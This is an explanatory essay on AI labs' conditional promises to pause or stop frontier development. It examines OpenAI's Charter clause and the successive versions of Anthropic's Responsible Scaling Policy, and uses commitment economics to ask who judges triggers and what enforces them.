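# AI labs' conditional promises to pause or stop: who judges them and what enforces them

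## What does an AI lab promise when it names conditions for stopping?

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Some have said publicly that they would pause development, hold back a model or stop competing with other developers if certain things happened. These are conditional commitments, meaning public promises to act in a stated way if a stated condition is met. The condition is called an exit condition if the promised act is to pause, stop competing or leave frontier development. A trigger is the event or finding that obliges the lab to act as promised. The main examples of these commitments come from OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops Claude.

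OpenAI made its promise in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The company was working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It worried that the last stage of that work would become a race with no time for precautions. So under the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first.

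Anthropic (2023) made its promise five years later, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, by which it meant the risk of an AI model directly causing, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to pause scaling its models (making them more capable), delay releasing them, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the matching safety procedures. Anthropic has since rewritten the RSP, and OpenAI left its promise out of the principles it issued in April 2026, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026).

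### The four parts of a promise to stop

Any promise to pause or stop has a condition, a judge who decides whether the condition has been met, a promised act, and a sanction for failing to act. A lab can define one of these precisely without mentioning another.

| | OpenAI, Charter (2018) | Anthropic, RSP (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A careful project comes close to AGI before OpenAI | Anthropic's models outgrow its safeguards |
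| Judge | Nobody named | Anthropic itself |
| Promised act | Stop competing and start assisting | Pause training, delay release, or both |
| Sanction | None | No penalty, but internal reporting of failures |

Anthropic's condition was much more exact. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each higher level brought stricter rules for releasing a model and for protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks.

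Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training technique. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin between the alarm and the point of real concern. A model that fell just short of the alarm at one test would have grown about fourfold in effective compute by the next, still within the sixfold margin.

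OpenAI gave only one example of a possible trigger: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" and did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". Anyone applying the example would have to forecast another organisation's progress on unfinished and perhaps secret work.

OpenAI did not say who would make that forecast. Its reference to an agreement seems to imply that OpenAI would negotiate with the project ahead of it, at the moment when OpenAI would have the most to lose by conceding that it was behind.

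Anthropic set out a procedure under which it would judge the results itself. If a test gave a warning result and the next level's safeguards were ready, training could continue once the company had activated them. If they were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it concluded that the test was at fault, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. If it found that the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put that level's protections for the weights in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and convene a group including the chief executive and the head of information security to decide whether to delete them.

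Every outcome of this procedure depends on what the company itself concludes, including whether its alarm was false. Letting the company dismiss an alarm may be reasonable, since a test designed to give early warning will sometimes give it too early. But an outsider who wants to know whether the conditions for stopping have been met has to rely on the company, which would bear the burden of stopping.

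The labs also differ in how clearly they described what they would do. OpenAI did not specify whether "stop competing" meant ending a training run, withdrawing products from sale, or lending staff and computers to the other project. Anthropic's pause covered the training of new models and, where necessary, their release. Customers would keep access to existing models that had passed safety evaluations, and the company committed to managing its finances so that it could afford the pause. Anthropic described the pause as temporary in its launch announcement.

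The two texts are most alike on sanctions. OpenAI stated no consequence for breaking its word. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy and on any deficiencies. It also promised a channel for staff to report non-compliance anonymously. These measures make a breach harder to hide from the company's own leadership but attach no penalty to it. Anthropic also kept the power to change the policy. Its board could approve an amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but the policy did not require the trustees to agree. The only other safeguard was a promise to record changes publicly in the document before they took effect.

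### Three kinds of promise

A lab can promise to hold back a particular model until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's 2023 RSP is a promise of this kind, and the pause ends when the lab has made enough progress on safety. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not treat danger from other companies' language models as a reason to accept the same danger from its own, because doing so would invite a "race to the bottom". As the one exception, it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, were about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

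A lab can instead promise to hold back as long as its rivals do too. Appendix A of the current RSP contains competitor-contingent commitments of this kind. The lab gives up less under such a promise because it does not have to fall behind alone. But whether the condition is met then depends partly on companies that have promised nothing, so the judge has to know what those companies are doing as well as what the lab's own models can do.

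Third, a lab could promise to leave the race if its reason for entering no longer holds. A safety-minded lab needs a founding justification, an account of why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. If that account stops being true, better safeguards on the next model do not restore it. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause comes closest to such a promise, although a competitor's progress would trigger it.

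A lab can also keep the option to stop without promising to use it. In an April 2026 update to its RSP, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even where the policy does not require one. Any company has that freedom, and unless it names a condition under which it must pause, nobody can say that it broke its word by not pausing.

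### Why the labs said they had to build frontier AI

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The founders hoped to grow OpenAI into that institution, as a nonprofit with no need to earn a financial return. They did not say what would show that the plan had failed or become unnecessary.

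The stop-and-assist clause supplied part of an answer three years later. If another careful institution was already ahead, the world had what OpenAI had set out to provide, and a second contender would only add to the pressure. OpenAI said in the same Charter that it would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others reach the goal. But it also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. If a careful rival pulled ahead, OpenAI would have to choose between the two statements. The clause also covers only one way for the justification to fail. No similar clause covers the case in which OpenAI itself stopped putting the general good before its own interest, or in which its presence was speeding up the race it feared.

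Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that safety research has to work with the most capable models. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models do prove very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work with large models could produce convincing evidence of it. Using other companies' models through a public interface would not be enough, because work such as interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) requires developing systems in-house. Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems.

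Anthropic makes a further argument in the governing document for its models, published in January 2026. According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), the company argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than less cautious ones.

These arguments rest on premises that could turn out false. Outside researchers might gain enough access to other developers' models to do the same work. Competition from Anthropic might push its rivals to move faster. Anthropic might become no more careful than its rivals. Governments might agree to slow everyone down, so that powerful AI was no longer coming regardless of what Anthropic did. A lapse condition for the founding justification would specify one or more of these possibilities and what evidence would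 show that it had happened.

Anthropic came closest to such a promise when it discussed how hard AI safety might prove to be. In the "pessimistic scenario" of *Core views*, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should develop very advanced AI. Anthropic said its role would then be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could act to prevent dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it might work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime. It did not say which findings would establish either scenario, who would decide, or by when, and it did not promise to close its own frontier programme.

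There is a fair defence of this vagueness. Anthropic warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst cases could look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed, so a test fixed in 2023 might well have measured the wrong thing. But Anthropic also drew a demanding rule from this uncertainty, that it should assume it might be in such a scenario unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. That rule is hard to apply and easy to satisfy unless someone specifies what evidence is sufficient. The essay also doesn't discuss incentives, as Matuschak pointed out in *Anthropic*, a published note on it. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed its own justification.

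### Who can hold a company to its word

A company policy is not ordinarily a contract. In a contract, two parties exchange promises or something else of value, and each can sue if the other defaults. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the RSP as a set of protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting", and nobody gave anything in return. Anthropic noted when it announced the LTBT that members of the public do not contract directly with a corporation and so cannot bargain over the harms it imposes on them. Other kinds of law may still apply to a broken or misleading promise, but breach of contract is not an obvious claim.

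That leaves the people inside the company's legal structure. A board of directors oversees a corporation and chooses its chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with loyalty and care on behalf of others. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders can enforce this duty because only they can elect, remove or sue directors. OpenAI used the term more broadly when it wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", since humanity can't elect directors or bring a lawsuit.

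Anthropic and OpenAI are both now public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits over the long term. The PBC form lets directors give up profit for the sake of safety, but it does not oblige them to pause, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule. The California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company's board to consider only its mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when it decides questions of safety and security.

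OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which has no owners and controls the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. The two are less separate than this suggests, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which was published by campaigners.

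The Foundation's control comes from special voting stock called Class N, not from its investment, which was 26% of the Group when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold that whole stake, as the campaigner Catherine Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

Anthropic separates votes from money in a similar way, and its share classes have confusingly similar names. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, generally carry none. Two other classes carry votes but no economic rights. The LTBT's Class T stock elects a majority of the board, and the co-founders' single Class F share carries 50.1%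 of the vote on general stockholder matters. An investor can therefore own a large part of Anthropic's value and have little say in whether it stops.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission. For a promise to stop, that breaks down into four questions. Who decides whether the condition has been met? What binds the lab to act once it has? Does announcing the condition change what rivals do? Will the lab keep its promise when investors and competitors press it to continue?

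## What makes a promise to stop believable?

OpenAI and Anthropic attached no penalty to breaking their promises, so anyone who relied on them had to guess whether the lab would still choose to stop when the condition for stopping was met. A promise is a credible commitment if others expect the promiser to keep it because the promiser will be better off keeping it than breaking or rewriting it. Thomas Hobbes thought words alone were "too weak to hold men to the performance of their covenants" (quoted in Williamson, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, 1985). He thought people also had to fear the consequences of breaking their word or take pride in keeping it, and that such pride was rare among those who pursue wealth or command.

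### Why a sincere promise can fail

A promise can fail even if the person making it means it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants no houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build dams and levees there, because nobody who believed this would build a house. But builders can work out that once houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. They build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

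The general argument has two periods. In the first, people choose an action x₁ based partly on the policy π₂ they expect in the second. By the time the government chooses π₂, x₁ has already happened. A government that does its best from then on ignores how expectations of π₂ affected x₁, whereas the best plan made at the start takes that effect into account. The two choices coincide only if expectations of π₂ don't affect x₁, or if x₁ doesn't affect how well things turn out.

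The government in Kydland and Prescott's model weighs the whole future each time it decides, so they did not blame the problem on short-sightedness or bad character. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on conflicting interests either.

A lab's promise to stop has a similar structure. Much of the benefit may come early, if cautious researchers join the lab, customers trust it and officials hold off on regulating it. By the time the condition for stopping is met, the lab has already had those benefits and mostly faces the losses from stopping, though it may still want people to believe its next promise.

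### Tying one's own hands

One remedy is to set a penalty in advance for breaking the promise. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. Paying even $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than he is willing to spend, so the seller can believe that $16,000 is his limit.

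Schelling himself pointed out a weakness in the bet, which is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Bets with many people are safer, because the seller would have to negotiate with all of them. A lab that can amend its own policy is in a much weaker position, because it can release itself from its promise.

The buyer's bet works because the seller can't release him from it. A promise to someone, by contrast, works only if that person can enforce it. Schelling noted that the "right" to be sued lets corporations borrow money and sign contracts with people who would otherwise have no way to hold them to their word. A lab that makes a pledge to the public at large gives nobody an obvious way to enforce it.

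Schelling also thought that a threat should leave as little room as possible for judgement in carrying it out, because the other side will see any loophole and discount the threat. In 1950 the US agency running Marshall Plan aid to Europe announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not settled what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or cut any country's aid. Nobody can check a lab's promise to delay a model, either, if the lab never announced a planned release date.

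If people can't observe what they care about, they can tie a promise to something related that they can observe. In Schelling's example, someone buying votes in a secret ballot can't check how each person voted, so he may have to promise payment if his candidate wins. A lab might similarly tie its promise to the computing power used in a training run, which is easier to measure than how dangerous the model is. But the promise would then sometimes require a pause for a harmless model, or none for a dangerous one.

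A lab can also stake its reputation, provided the public knows both what it promised and what it did. But Schelling observed that someone who wants to retreat will look for an excuse, preferably a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". A lab that weakens its policy and calls the change an improvement may damage its reputation less than one that openly breaks the policy.

### Hostages

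A promiser can also hand over something valuable that it forfeits if it breaks the promise. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) calls such security a hostage. Williamson's 1985 book gives a simple model of why anyone would offer one. A buyer orders goods, and the supplier spends k on equipment that has no other use. The buyer then learns how much the goods are worth to him, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and either goes ahead or cancels.

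The supplier needs to break even on average. If its other costs are v and the buyer can cancel for free, it must charge a price p = v + k/(1 − p), where 1 − p is the chance that the buyer goes ahead. If the buyer posts a hostage worth k, which the supplier keeps on cancellation, the price is only v + k. With v at 0.2 and k at 0.1, the buyer pays about 0.36 without a hostage and 0.30 with one, so he has a reason to offer it.

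A lab has that reason only if someone offers it better terms in return. A government could do this when deciding whether to grant a licence, and so could a large customer or an insurer. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no terms to offer.

A hostage must also matter enough to the promiser, and its holder must be willing to act. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshall's son William as security for an agreement. Stephen then left with his army, and John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. Stephen returned, demanded surrender and threatened to kill the boy. John replied that he had another son and could make more, and Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat. A regulator might be in Stephen's position if it could punish a lab only by shutting down services the country relied on.

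The opposite danger is that the holder will be too eager to claim a breach. Williamson warned that someone who wants to keep a hostage may contrive a breach, so a king who loves two daughters equally may do better to offer the ugly one as the hostage. Similarly, a competitor who stood to receive a lab's forfeited money would have a reason to allege a breach even if none had occurred. If the money went to someone with no interest in the matter, perhaps nobody would bother to investigate. The lab also can't forfeit more than it has. Schelling made the same point about a contractor with no assets to pay damages, who may be unable to make a convincing promise.

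### Conditions that no court can check

Hostages work best when everyone can tell whether the promiser has forfeited them, which is hard to arrange for a complicated promise. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argued that all complex contracts are incomplete because people have limited foresight. He also expected parties to abandon the spirit of cooperation when a disturbance makes the stakes high. An event that triggers a promise to stop frontier AI development would probably differ in its details from what people foresaw, and stopping would be very expensive.

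In another Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) asked who decides the matters that a contract leaves out. He imagined a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal but can't list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract doesn't cover it. The mine's owner can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce, or demand a high price for switching to coal with less ash. The right to decide what the contract omits, which Hart calls a residual control right, belongs to the owner of the asset, so the plant could have protected itself by buying the mine.

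"Safety-conscious" in OpenAI's clause is open to interpretation, much like "pure". The lab controls its own models and computers, so it decides what the term means. A judge could easily establish whether a lab had released a model before a given date, but would find it much harder to establish whether the lab's safeguards were good enough, because most of the evidence would be inside the lab and experts might disagree about what it meant.

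Venture capitalists have a partial solution to this problem. Hart describes a study by Kaplan and Strömberg, which found that control in start-up deals often depends on verifiable financial measures. For instance, if a company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level, the investor may gain control of the board without having to prove that the founder broke a promise. A lab could likewise agree to let someone else decide about further training if a measurable event occurs. But the measure would need to be as hard to dispute as audited earnings, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy left the company free to conclude that a warning had come from a faulty test.

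Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, fellow Nobel winners, challenged Hart's first explanation of incomplete contracts, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. The practical difficulty remains despite this dispute, because real contracts do have gaps.

### Stopping, breaking or rewriting

An invented example can put these considerations together. Suppose that a lab has promised to stop under some condition, and the trigger comes. It has three options:

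- Stopping costs G, mainly in lost revenue and lost ground to competitors.
- Breaking the promise costs d × e × P, where d is the chance that someone finds the lab in breach, e is the chance that someone with power then acts, and P is the penalty.
- Rewriting the promise so that it no longer applies costs A, which includes bad publicity, resignations and any procedure the lab must go through.

The lab stops only if G is the smallest of the three costs. Suppose G is $40 billion, P is $100 billion and A is $5 billion, while d is 0.6 and e is 0.5. Breaking the promise then has an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $30 billion. Rewriting it costs only $5 billion, so the lab rewrites it.

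| Change to the example | Stop | Break | Rewrite | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 5 | Rewrite |
| Penalty doubles to 200 | 40 | 60 | 5 | Rewrite |
| Rewriting costs 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 | Break |
| Rewriting costs 50 and d rises to 0.9 | 40 | 45 | 50 | Stop |
| Stopping costs only 4 | 4 | 30 | 5 | Stop |

Doubling the penalty doesn't help, because a lab that has rewritten its promise is no longer breaking it. Making the promise harder to rewrite isn't enough either, because the lab would then break it instead. Unless the cost of stopping falls, rewriting the promise and breaking it must each cost the lab more than 40. If d and e stay the same, that requires a penalty above about 133 and a much higher cost of rewriting.

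Each of the earlier difficulties lowers one of these numbers. A vague condition lowers d, because the lab can deny that the condition has been met. A reluctant enforcer lowers e, and a shortage of assets limits P. The cost of rewriting, A, is low if the lab can amend its policy on its own and present the change as an improvement.

Raising A has limits too. *What shall we do with the bad dictator?* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2014) studies a similar commitment, the promise to prosecute dictators instead of offering them amnesty. By setting up the International Criminal Court, governments made breaking that promise worse for themselves, which deters some crimes. But if a dictator behaves so badly that keeping him in place would be worse than breaking the promise, governments will still grant the amnesty. Similarly, a lab that would keep its promise if a pause cost 40 might break it if the pause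 cost 400, and the lab's revenue may grow a great deal between making the promise and having to keep it.

It may therefore be more practical to lower G. A lab can keep enough money in reserve to survive a pause, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023. It could also divide one long stop into a series of short delays. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each might cheat if the other paid first, but if they take turns paying small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. Dividing the stop works less well if the lab can cancel all the remaining delays with one amendment, because it will then weigh what it would lose by making that amendment against what it would lose by going through with all the delays.

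The example leaves out people who keep their word because they think they should. It also treats the costs as known, whereas a real board would be guessing at most of them. A lab that cares about the harm it might do would count the harm avoided by stopping, which lowers G and could make it negative. Outsiders then need to know whether the lab does care about this.

### Binding a lab and revealing its character

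A promise can change what a lab will do or reveal what the lab was already like. These functions are easy to confuse because a hostage can serve both. *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, starts with a simple model of how a hostage binds the person who posts it, and later adds its value as a signal.

Outsiders can learn how careful a lab is from its promise only if a careless lab would not want to make the same one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the trigger has an even chance of occurring and that any lab making the promise gains 7 in goodwill. A careful lab puts its loss from stopping at 10, because it counts the harm avoided, while a careless lab puts it at 40. Either would lose 30 by breaking the promise, as before, and neither can rewrite it. The careful lab would stop if the trigger occurred, so its expected loss is 5, less than the 7 it gains, and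 it makes the promise. The careless lab would break the promise, for an expected loss of 15, so it stays silent, and outsiders can tell the two apart.

If both labs would lose only 5 by rewriting their promises, each expects to lose only 2.5 by making one. Both will make the promise and rewrite it if the trigger comes. A promise this easy to rewrite therefore doesn't make either lab stop, and outsiders learn nothing about either lab from it.

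An outsider might do better to ignore stated commitments and watch what labs do. Rosenstock (2023) argued in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that statements of ethical commitment can signal ethical intent only if they correspond reliably to how the companies behave. Any visible action by a company can be a signal, even if the company didn't intend it as one. An outsider could ask whether a lab has ever delayed a profitable model, published unflattering results or let critics inspect its work. These actions require some sacrifice and are harder to fake than a document. A scrupulous lab might also make fewer promises than a careless one, because it worries more about breaking them.

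This is a good reason not to read policies in isolation, but conduct is imperfect evidence too. A lab that gave up a month's sales may not give up its place at the frontier, where much more is at stake. Companies can also learn which behaviour outsiders reward and perform it for show, a risk Rosenstock calls gamification. And if a lab has never named a condition for stopping, outsiders can't tell whether it should have stopped, so a stated promise can be useful as a standard for judging conduct even if it isn't binding.

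### Escape clauses and a free hand

One serious argument against making promises harder to escape is that circumstances can change. Suppose a lab promises to stop all training if one of its models passes a certain test of hacking skill. By then, criminals may already have a comparable model from elsewhere, and the lab's next model may be the best available defence. A rigid promise would then force the lab to do harm. Williamson noted that even the adjustments people write into contracts for foreseen events are often mistaken, possibly because the parties understand their business better by the time those events occur.

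Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list "Rigidity and Mistaken Commitments" among the problems that could arise between AI agents, and propose research on limiting the agents' ability to commit themselves. The same concern applies to companies, and Anthropic has given its own arguments for flexibility. A board may make a better decision by using everything it knows at the time than by following a rule its predecessors wrote.

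Kydland and Prescott would reply that people can't rely on such a board's promise because they foresee how it will decide. But a binding rule can require different acts in different circumstances, and their framework allows plans that depend on events people can observe. A lab can write an exception for a particular danger and remain bound in every other case.

Williamson reproduces a clause of this kind from a 32-year coal supply agreement between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. The companies acknowledged that they could not foresee everything and allowed either one to claim that events had made the agreement unfair. A price more than 10% away from the market price counted as a hardship. Neither company could change the terms alone. The claimant had to supply supporting data, and if the two sides could not agree within 60 days, the matter went to arbitration.

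Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a loose escape clause, which applied if a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe and required Anthropic to consult governments. The board was also free to amend the policy, and a lab that can freely change its promise has little need of an escape clause.

Kydland and Prescott also wanted rules to be simple, so that any departure would be obvious, and slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested that Congress might legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. In the invented example, suppose the pause would last a year and cost 40, and an amendment takes effect a year after the lab announces it. The lab would bear the whole cost of the pause before the amendment took effect, so rewriting the promise would cost 45 instead of 5. The lab would still break the promise, at a cost of 30, unless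 enforcement also improved.

A lab that expected to reach the trigger could announce its amendment early, so the delay before an amendment takes effect has to be longer than the lab can predict ahead. An emergency exception would undo the delay if the lab could declare the emergency itself. A long delay also keeps a mistaken rule in force for longer, which is the harm that defenders of discretion fear.

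No set of exceptions will cover every case, so somebody has to have the right to decide the cases left over. If the lab's management has that right, the people deciding also lose if the lab stops. Schelling suggested giving such decisions to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the commitment and who bears none of the other losses. Such an agent would be more likely to stop when stopping would hurt the lab, including when stopping was a mistake.

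## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause on its own?

The hypothetical lab in the previous section had less to lose by rewriting its promise than by stopping or breaking it. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its own promise to pause when it issued version 3.0 of the RSP. In 2023 it had told the British government that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Since the rewrite, it has promised to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

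### What the 2023 wording allowed

The first version was strongly worded. In it, Anthropic wrote that "We commit to pause training" before a model's abilities outgrow the measures for keeping it secure. It called the security and testing rules for ASL-3 models "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. "Binding" may have meant only that the rules would have a real effect, but Anthropic did say where it was promising less. For example, it described its internal forecasts of what future models could do as "not hard commitments".

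Anthropic also said it would update the framework, including by correcting existing safety levels. It expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level or slightly modifying a test. It mentioned substantially loosening the framework only for an extreme emergency, and a competitor simply moving faster would not have qualified.

### Looser rules and a wider exception, 2024 to 2025

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, kept the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new text as more flexible but said the company was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

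Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as the one it could not secure. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

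Version 2.0 was stricter in one respect than the 2023 policy, which required action only after a test indicated danger. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

Most of the other changes gave the company more flexibility. It stopped specifying its tests in advance and let staff build a case from whatever evidence they thought relevant. It dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Early signs of self-replication, which had required ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, now required only further investigation.

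Some of these changes followed lapses that Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the listed tasks without amending the policy, though the text could be read as requiring an amendment. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and nothing suggests otherwise. It concluded that it should track compliance better and that the policy needed more flexibility. When a company relaxes rules it has failed to meet, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is correcting bad rules or lowering its standards.

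One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post about version 2.0, objected that practically nothing was now predefined. The commenter said employees would design the tests, compile the results and send them to a chief executive with a large incentive to release the model.

The change that mattered most in the later dispute was in a footnote to the rule on policy changes. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reason was that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would admit how high the overall risk was, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in urging the US government to act.

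This exception was much wider than the 2023 one. The other developer no longer had to be a rogue actor about to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments before loosening its rules. Anthropic had also accepted a version of an argument it had rejected a year earlier, that danger from other companies' models could make danger from its own more acceptable.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1 from March, still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not appear in neat groups.

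In May, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued in its changelog that the main danger at that level was many people getting hold of an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the model's safeguards than through theft. That argument may be right, but the change also meant the company had less to do before it could say it met the standard.

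### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for version 3.0 (2026). In the new version, the company said its previous policy had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did. It now saw this as a mistake, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do.

The new text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for the most advanced systems, those that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system be able to argue strongly that it will not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including a user or thief backed by a leading state. This would probably require security at roughly Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND.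 Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, monitor its internal development closely, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic still makes some unconditional promises. It will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against the use of its models to make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a Risk Report assessing the overall danger from its models every three to six months. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, and publicly grade itself against them. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", the phrase it used in 2023 for its internal forecasts.

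Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, analysed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in March 2026. They point out that Anthropic weakened its promise to add stronger safeguards later, but did not lower any already in place. It used to start from a high standard that it might lower if rivals did not match it, and it now starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals match the higher standard or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund also note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unconditional commitments.

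### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments whose terms depend on its competitors. Their wording is unchanged from version 3.0. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence required | Promised act |
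|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this, until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Meet or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as Anthropic can tell. Delay development and deployment as needed until it does |
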